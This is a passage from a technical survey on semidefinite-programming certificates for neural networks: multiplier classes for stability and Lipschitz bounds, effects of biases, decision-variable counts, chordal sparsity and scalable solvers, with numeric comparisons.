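| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | Time at N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope-restricted, lifting | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 | 0.50 s |
| Slope-restricted, filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 | 0.76 s |
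| ReLU, lifting | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 | 0.79 s |
| ReLU, filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 | 1.34 s |

At N = 0, all four methods take between 0.39 and 0.46 seconds. The filter with a single delay gives a smaller bound than lifting over four steps, and it takes 0.40 seconds for slope-restricted functions.

In this example, comparing values across time tightens the bound more than knowing that the activation function is ReLU. Adding one delay lowers the slope-restricted bound from 14.22 to 1.787, while switching to the static ReLU constraints lowers it only to 4.017.

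The slope-restricted bound does not fall below 1.698 because it is exact. If φ(v) = v, the loop is linear, and its largest amplification over all frequencies is 1.698, so only constraints that exclude the identity function can give a lower bound. For ReLU, the true gain is at least 1, because a single positive pulse in the first disturbance passes through the first neuron unchanged, and both pre-activations then stay at or below zero. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 13.6% too high.

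The paper does not report a run with diagonal matrices Q_j, which would couple each neuron only with its own past, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the two neurons sharing an activation function.

### Acausal multipliers for neural network controllers

Pauli and colleagues studied feedback loops in which a neural network controls a machine. They looked for a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop returns to its steady state. Their region is an ellipsoid containing all deviations x̃ from the steady state with x̃ᵀXx̃ ≤ 1. They minimised the trace of X because a smaller trace usually means a larger ellipsoid.

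The method first limits the deviation of each first-layer pre-activation from its steady-state value to δ. Interval bounds then give the possible deviations in later layers, which determine local slope and sector limits for each neuron. One LMI proves stability under these limits, and further LMIs ensure that trajectories starting in the ellipsoid never violate the limit δ. Increasing δ allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the slope limits, so an outer search looks for the best δ.

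The main example is a vehicle steering controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The model includes a limit on the steering angle and an uncertain component with a gain of up to 0.1. All the Zames–Falb multipliers in the table have diagonal matrices and a horizon of one step.

| Multipliers | Smallest trace | Largest feasible δ | Decision variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
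| Causal | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 123.9 s |
| Acausal | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

Comparing each neuron with its own previous value lowers the trace by 29%. Adding the anticausal part lowers it by only another 1% and takes 17 times as long. An earlier analysis of the same controller with causal multipliers reached a trace of 2.9 at δ = 0.6, so part of the improvement over that result comes from the search for δ.

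The other example, an inverted pendulum whose controller has two layers of five tanh neurons and no biases, shows the opposite pattern. Coupling over time within single neurons gave almost no visible improvement over static diagonal multipliers. Coupling the neurons of each layer, or of both layers together, gave a clearly larger region. The paper shows these results only as plots, so readers can't determine the exact size of the gain.

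The coupled results may also be invalid. The theorem for repeated functions allows each neuron its own pair of slope limits even when the matrices couple the neurons, but coupled neurons must share one pair, as noted earlier. For example, two tanh neurons whose inputs stay in [−0.5, 0.5] and [−3, 3] have lower slope limits of 0.786 and 0.010 and an upper limit of 1. At v = (0.5, 0.4), the pair product built from these separate limits is about −0.005, although it should be nonnegative. The pendulum results are sound if the computation used one common range for all coupled neurons, but the paper does not say whether it did.

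### Biases and non-zero steady states

Zames–Falb constraints compare signals with zero, so a stability proof requires the loop's steady state to be at zero. Biases usually move it elsewhere. Measuring all signals from their steady-state values gives neuron i the shifted function φ̃_i(d) = φ(v*_i + d) − φ(v*_i) from the section on full-block multipliers. Two neurons with different steady-state inputs v*_i then generally cannot be paired, whether at the same time or at different times.

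Each neuron still applies the same φ̃_i at every step, so the coupling between its past and present remains valid. The matrices Q_j become diagonal, and the conditions reduce to those of the original scalar multiplier. For neuron i, the ith diagonal entry of Q_j must be non-positive for every j ≠ 0, and the sum of these entries over all j, including j = 0, must be non-negative. Full-block multipliers can also still be used, including the version by Pauli and colleagues that covers both the values and their changes between steps.

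If φ is slope-restricted, the shifted function φ̃_i has the same slope limits and is zero at zero, so it belongs to the same class. A Zames–Falb multiplier that proves stability for the whole class therefore proves it for every steady state. *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals* (2024) covers the case of a loop with one nonlinearity and a constant input. If a suitable multiplier exists, the output settles at a steady value that depends on the input, and small persistent noise causes only small fluctuations around that value.

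Multipliers that require φ to be odd give no such guarantee, because a shifted odd function is usually not odd. The follow-up *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. The doubly dominant multipliers therefore do not apply to a tanh network with biases, even for pairs of values from the same neuron.

The special ReLU constraints are lost as well, and the loop with one neuron shows how much depends on them. Without a bias it is stable for every α. Now add a constant to the pre-activation so that the steady state moves to v* = 1. The shifted activation function is

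max(0, 1 + d) − 1 = max(−1, d),

which is the function from the counterexample above. At α = 0.9115, the loop can thus repeat the same three values forever instead of settling. A margin of 181.5, or any other margin above 0.9115, is false for this loop, although the bias is the only thing that has changed. The slope-restricted margin of 0.9109 remains true.

At α = 1, the steady state of the biased loop is still locally stable, because the poles of the linear loop lie inside the unit circle. But from other starting points the loop approaches a cycle in which the deviation d takes the values 2.26, −2.47 and −1.32. Local and global stability are therefore equivalent only for ReLU loops without biases, a case for which *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) also proves the equivalence.

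Most published stability results for ReLU loops leave out biases. The models in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers by Vahedi Noori and colleagues have no biases, and the papers' certificates prove convergence to zero. Ebihara and colleagues allow an external signal inside the activation function, and a constant signal would act as a bias. But their theorem only bounds the energy of the response, up to any given time, by a multiple of the energy of the signal. For a constant signal, the average size of the response therefore stays bounded, though the response may still oscillate forever, as in the example.

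For ReLU, the pairs of neurons that Pauli and colleagues give up in networks with biases can be recovered if the steady state is known. A neuron with v*_i > 0 has the shifted function max(−v*_i, d), which equals v*_i · max(−1, d/v*_i). Dividing the signals of each such neuron by its own v*_i therefore puts all of them back on one graph. With w̃ and s̃ for the shifted signals, any two of these neurons satisfy

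(w̃_i/v*_i − w̃_j/v*_j)(s̃_i/v*_i − s̃_j/v*_j) ≥ 0,

at the same time or at different times. The same inequality holds for two neurons with negative v*_i. If v*_i is positive and v*_j negative, exchanging the roles of w̃ and s̃ for neuron j and reversing their signs gives

(w̃_i/v*_i + s̃_j/|v*_j|)(s̃_i/v*_i + w̃_j/|v*_j|) ≥ 0.

In the earlier example with v* = (1, −1), the shifted inputs (0.5, 1) violated the ordinary pair inequality, but they satisfy the new one. They give w̃ = (0.5, 0) and s̃ = (0, 1), so its left side is 1.5 · 0 = 0. None of the loop analyses above uses these rescaled pairs, so their effect on stability margins and gain bounds is unknown.

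## Decision variables and solving time

A multiplier is a matrix of unknowns. The table gives the number of free entries in this matrix for n neurons.

| Multipliers | Unknowns | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | n | 10 | 100 |
| Symmetric, doubly hyperdominant | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 | 5,050 |
| Any doubly hyperdominant | n² | 100 | 10,000 |
| ReLU products, Metzler form | 2n² + n | 210 | 20,100 |

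The last row follows from the form given by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, in which the symmetric matrices Q₂ and Q₃ have n(n + 1)/2 entries each and Q̃ has n². A general symmetric 2n × 2n matrix M has just as many independent entries, so no static class has more unknowns in M itself. The larger classes take more computation because of the number of conditions that keep M valid.

The complete ReLU set has 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, and the usual substitute for copositivity adds an auxiliary matrix with non-negative entries for each one. At n = 10, there are 1,024 of these matrices with 55 entries each, which adds 56,320 unknowns to the 210 in M. At n = 100, there would be about 10³⁰ conditions. The complete set for differences, as Vahedi Noori and colleagues state it, has 4ⁿ conditions on matrices of twice the size, which adds about 220 million auxiliary unknowns at n = 10. The shorter description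 by Biertümpfel and colleagues has 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions and needs 107,520 auxiliary unknowns at n = 10.

Some programs also include unnecessary unknowns. The SDP that Vahedi Noori and colleagues solve for the product class contains both parts of the copositivity substitute and a separate weight for each equality, for a total of 4n² + 3n unknowns, or 430 at n = 10. Dropping the semidefinite part, which cannot improve the certificate, leaves the 210 unknowns of the Metzler form.

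### Growth with the horizon

Lifting a feedback loop over N steps produces nN neurons, so a doubly hyperdominant matrix has n²N² entries. The stored-energy matrix P stays the same size, although it grows with N in some older forms of lifting.

A filter that spans the same N steps has N − 1 delays and only (2N − 1)n² multiplier entries, but it stores 2n(N − 1) past values, and P needs an entry for every pair of them. With 10 neurons, four states and 10 steps, lifting has 10,000 unknowns in the multiplier and 10 in P, whereas the filter has 1,900 in the multiplier and 17,020 in P.

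The filter's stored values add many unknowns even when the multipliers are diagonal. In the vehicle steering example of the previous section, with 64 neurons and a horizon of one step, the filter stores 128 values. The entries of P for these values account for 8,256 of the 9,442 unknowns in the acausal program.

### The cost of a solver step

Most SDP solvers use an interior-point method, which typically takes a few dozen steps and solves a system of linear equations at each one. With m unknowns and a dense matrix of d rows, a step takes on the order of

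md³ + m²d² + m³

operations, and the system occupies m² numbers in memory.

For one hidden layer and a small input, d is close to n. Diagonal multipliers have m = n, so the work grows as n⁴. A weight for every pair makes m about n²/2, so the work grows as n⁶. Ten times as many neurons therefore requires 10,000 times the work with diagonal multipliers and a million times the work with a weight for every pair. Memory can become the limit before solving time does. At eight bytes per number, the m × m system for all pairs takes 0.2 GB at n = 100 and 2,000 GB at n = 1,000.

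According to the formula, doubling the number of layers multiplies the work per step by about 16 when the multipliers are diagonal. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) write in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that the computation needed for SDP-based Lipschitz estimation grows exponentially with depth, which is faster than the formula gives.

These estimates assume a problem without structure, and real solving times can depend much less on m. In the three-neuron Lipschitz example, the complete set had 1,365 multiplier unknowns and the diagonal class had 3, but the complete set took only 12 times as long to solve. Each auxiliary matrix appears in a single condition, so a solver can eliminate its entries locally before dealing with the unknowns that the conditions share. In very small problems, overhead outweighs the difference in size. For the two-neuron loop with lifting, the ReLU program with 10 multiplier unknowns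 took 0.82 seconds and the one with 36 took 0.44 seconds.

The form of the problem given to the solver can matter more than the choice of multipliers. In *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, Xue and colleagues report that DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a matrix of size 484, even on a server with 692 GB. Converting the same problem to its dual before passing it to the solver often made solving more than 10 times faster. They found this surprising because the solver works on the primal and the dual at once.

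The original form is probably slow because it treats the whole LMI matrix as an unknown and adds one equation per entry. At size 484 that is about 117,000 equations, and storing their linear system alone would take roughly 110 GB. The dual form has one equation per multiplier weight. If this is right, pair weights would add relatively little to the original form's solving time, because its size depends mainly on d.

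### Sparsity in a three-layer network

Take a network with 40 inputs and three hidden layers of 40 neurons, and write x⁰ for the input and x¹, x², x³ for the layers' outputs. With diagonal multipliers T₁, T₂ and T₃, the activation constraints contribute the matrix

[0, W⁰ᵀT₁, 0, 0; T₁W⁰, −2T₁, W¹ᵀT₂, 0; 0, T₂W¹, −2T₂, W²ᵀT₃; 0, 0, T₃W², −2T₃]

to the LMI, leaving out the row and column for the constant. Only neighbouring layers meet in a nonzero block, because the pre-activation of each layer depends on the layer before it and on nothing else.

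A solver can use these zeros to split the large matrix into smaller ones. The zeros define a graph with one node per row and an edge between two nodes if the corresponding entry may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle. For a chordal graph, the large matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each group of mutually connected nodes that cannot be enlarged. Here the groups are (x⁰, x¹), (x¹, x²) and (x², x³), so three matrices with 80 rows each replace one with 160, and the bound stays the same.

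A pair inequality between neurons of different layers fills in some of the zeros. If neuron i is in layer 1 and neuron j is in layer 3, the product (w_i − w_j)(v_i − v_j − w_i + w_j) contains w_j v_i, which links x³ to x⁰, and w_i w_j, which links x³ to x¹.

| Pairs in the multiplier | New nonzero blocks | Matrices after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only within layers | None | Three with 80 rows |
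| Also between neighbouring layers | x⁰–x², x¹–x³ | Two with 120 rows |
| All pairs | x⁰–x², x¹–x³, x⁰–x³ | One with 160 rows |

Coupling within a layer makes T₁, T₂ and T₃ dense but creates no new blocks. The ReLU products within a layer also fit in the existing blocks, since they involve only that layer and the one before.

At this depth, splitting saves little and adds unknowns. Two of the three 80-row matrices share x¹ and two share x², so the solver also has to compute how to divide the shared blocks between them. This adds 1,640 unknowns to the 120 diagonal weights. But with 50 hidden layers, splitting reduces the sum of the cubed matrix sizes by a factor of about 330 if layers are not coupled, and about 100 if neighbouring layers are coupled. If all pairs are coupled, the matrix cannot be split.

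### Coupling fewer neurons

Coupling only within layers is the obvious compromise, and Xue and colleagues proved that any valid constraint on a single layer preserves the sparsity of DeepSDP. But the pairs that helped Fazlyab and colleagues were across layers, so coupling neighbouring layers may be better for deep networks. No published experiment has combined such coupling with splitting.

In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue and colleagues get finer control with a band, coupling only neurons whose indices differ by at most τ. After splitting, the matrices have at most n_k + n_(k+1) + τ rows, where n_k and n_(k+1) are the sizes of successive layers. The sparsity analysis also applies to output bounds, for which such a band is valid, though it is not valid for Lipschitz bounds.

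The largest network tested has 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. Including all pairs of neurons would require about three million weights and a matrix with 2,452 rows. A band with τ = 6 requires 17,129 weights, and its matrices have at most 106 rows. However, the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so which pairs fall within the band doesn't depend on how useful they are.

Neurons can also be grouped into blocks, each with its own multiplier, as in the aircraft collision experiment of Khalife and colleagues. In Metzler form, 30 blocks of 10 neurons have 6,300 unknowns, while a single multiplier for all 300 neurons would have 180,300. This much smaller m comes with some loss of sparsity when blocks span layers.

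The dual of the SDP can help select pairs. Its solution contains a value for every product of two signals, and one can insert these values into the inequality of any pair the SDP omits. If the result is negative, adding the pair may tighten the bound. If no omitted pair gives a negative result, adding all of them would not change the bound. The test takes only a few operations per pair, so one can start with diagonal weights and add couplings whose inequalities the dual solution violates.

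### Measured scale of the chordal methods

Xue and colleagues tested Chordal-DeepSDP, their split version of DeepSDP, on networks that predict the motion of a cart balancing a pole. Chaining t copies of a network predicts t time steps, and the combined network is t times as deep. With four hidden layers of 40 ReLUs per copy, the tests went up to 30 steps, or 120 hidden layers and 4,800 neurons. The unsplit program in its original form sometimes failed at three steps.

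The claims that Xue and colleagues verify may link the input directly to the output, as a bound on the gain does. Such a claim adds a block between x⁰ and the last hidden layer, so the graph is no longer chordal. Treating the last layer as connected to every other layer makes the graph chordal again, but it also puts that layer in every small matrix. A second split removes the layer from most of these matrices. As printed, this split also applies to the final matrix, which would delete the entries that link the last two layers, so that matrix has to stay whole. Xue and colleagues have no proof that the second split preserves the bound, but they observed no loss.

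The second split was necessary for speed. With only the first split, the program was consistently more than three times slower than the unsplit program in dual form. With both splits, it scaled best on deep networks, but the unsplit dual program was still faster on shallow ones.

For Lipschitz bounds, the corresponding method, Chordal-LipSDP, was clearly faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not always with 10 or fewer. On the network with 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons, a band of τ = 8 or more sometimes used up all 125 GB of the machine's memory. Neither method helps with wide layers, because even the smallest matrix must contain two whole layers.

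### First-order solvers

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, avoid the large linear system altogether. Their program, LipDiff, replaces the condition C ⪯ 0 in LipSDP by a penalty and minimises

ζ + ρ · max(0, λ_max(C)),

where ζ is the original objective and λ_max(C) is the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix. If ρ is too small, violating the LMI can pay off and the result is not a true bound. Redundant constraints on the size of each activation limit the trace of the dual solution, and this limit gives a sufficient ρ in advance. Every trial point then yields a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time.

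The minimisation uses gradient steps on a graphics processor. It starts from weights that give the simplest Lipschitz bound, the product of the layers' norms. The table shows results for one output of each of three image classifiers.

| Classifier | Matrix size | Norm product | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 in 55 s | 4.90 in 29 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | Out of memory | 14.76 in 179 s |
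| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | Out of memory | 14.82 in 2,777 s |

The times are not directly comparable, because LipSDP ran on an ordinary processor. The LipDiff values are not fully optimised. On the second network, a variant with exact eigenvalues reached 13.08 in 559 seconds. For AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, the method had to split the network into parts and multiply their bounds. The result was 73% below the norm product.

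LipDiff uses only diagonal multipliers. Its penalty would also work with the pairwise constraints on differences from the section on Lipschitz bounds, because adding constraints cannot raise the trace limit. The weights of these constraints only have to be non-negative. But the constraints couple neurons, which makes the matrix less sparse, and sparse multiplication saved almost 90% of the running time on the CIFAR-10 network.

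### One layer at a time

The fastest methods process the LMI from the first layer to the last. For slopes in [0,1], Syed and Hu write the recursion as M₁ = I and

M_(k+1) = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k,

where W_k is the weight matrix of layer k and Λ_k its diagonal multiplier. Any choice that keeps every M_k positive definite gives a valid bound, and the last M_k and the output weights determine its value. The cost grows linearly with depth.

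ECLipsE-Gen-Local chooses each Λ_k by solving a small SDP that involves only the weights of two successive layers; its fastest version uses a formula instead. It also uses the bounds found so far to narrow the slope range of each neuron in the next layer. Because it fixes each Λ_k before processing the later layers, its bound can be looser than that of the full SDP with the same slope ranges. Syed and Hu use formulas throughout. The simplest sets Λ_k = c_k I/σ_k, where σ_k is the largest eigenvalue of W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ and c_k is any number between 0 and 2. An earlier method, ECLipsE-Fast, always takes c_k = 1.

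All these methods require diagonal multipliers, as does the 2026 analysis of feedback systems by Wang and colleagues. The recursion could handle a full-block multiplier within each layer, because this leaves the block pattern unchanged, but coupling across layers would break that pattern.

The small network with three ReLUs from the section on Lipschitz bounds allows a comparison of the whole range:

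| Method | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|
| Norm product | 2.53 |
| Recursion with c₁ = c₂ = 1 | 1.90 |
| Recursion with the best c₁ and c₂ | 1.60 |
| LipSDP, diagonal | 1.25 |
| Complete set for differences | 1.18 |

Solving the diagonal SDP instead of using the best recursion lowers the bound by 21%, and using the complete set lowers it by another 6%. Optimising the diagonal weights therefore helps considerably more here than adding the coupling, though the proportions may differ in larger networks.
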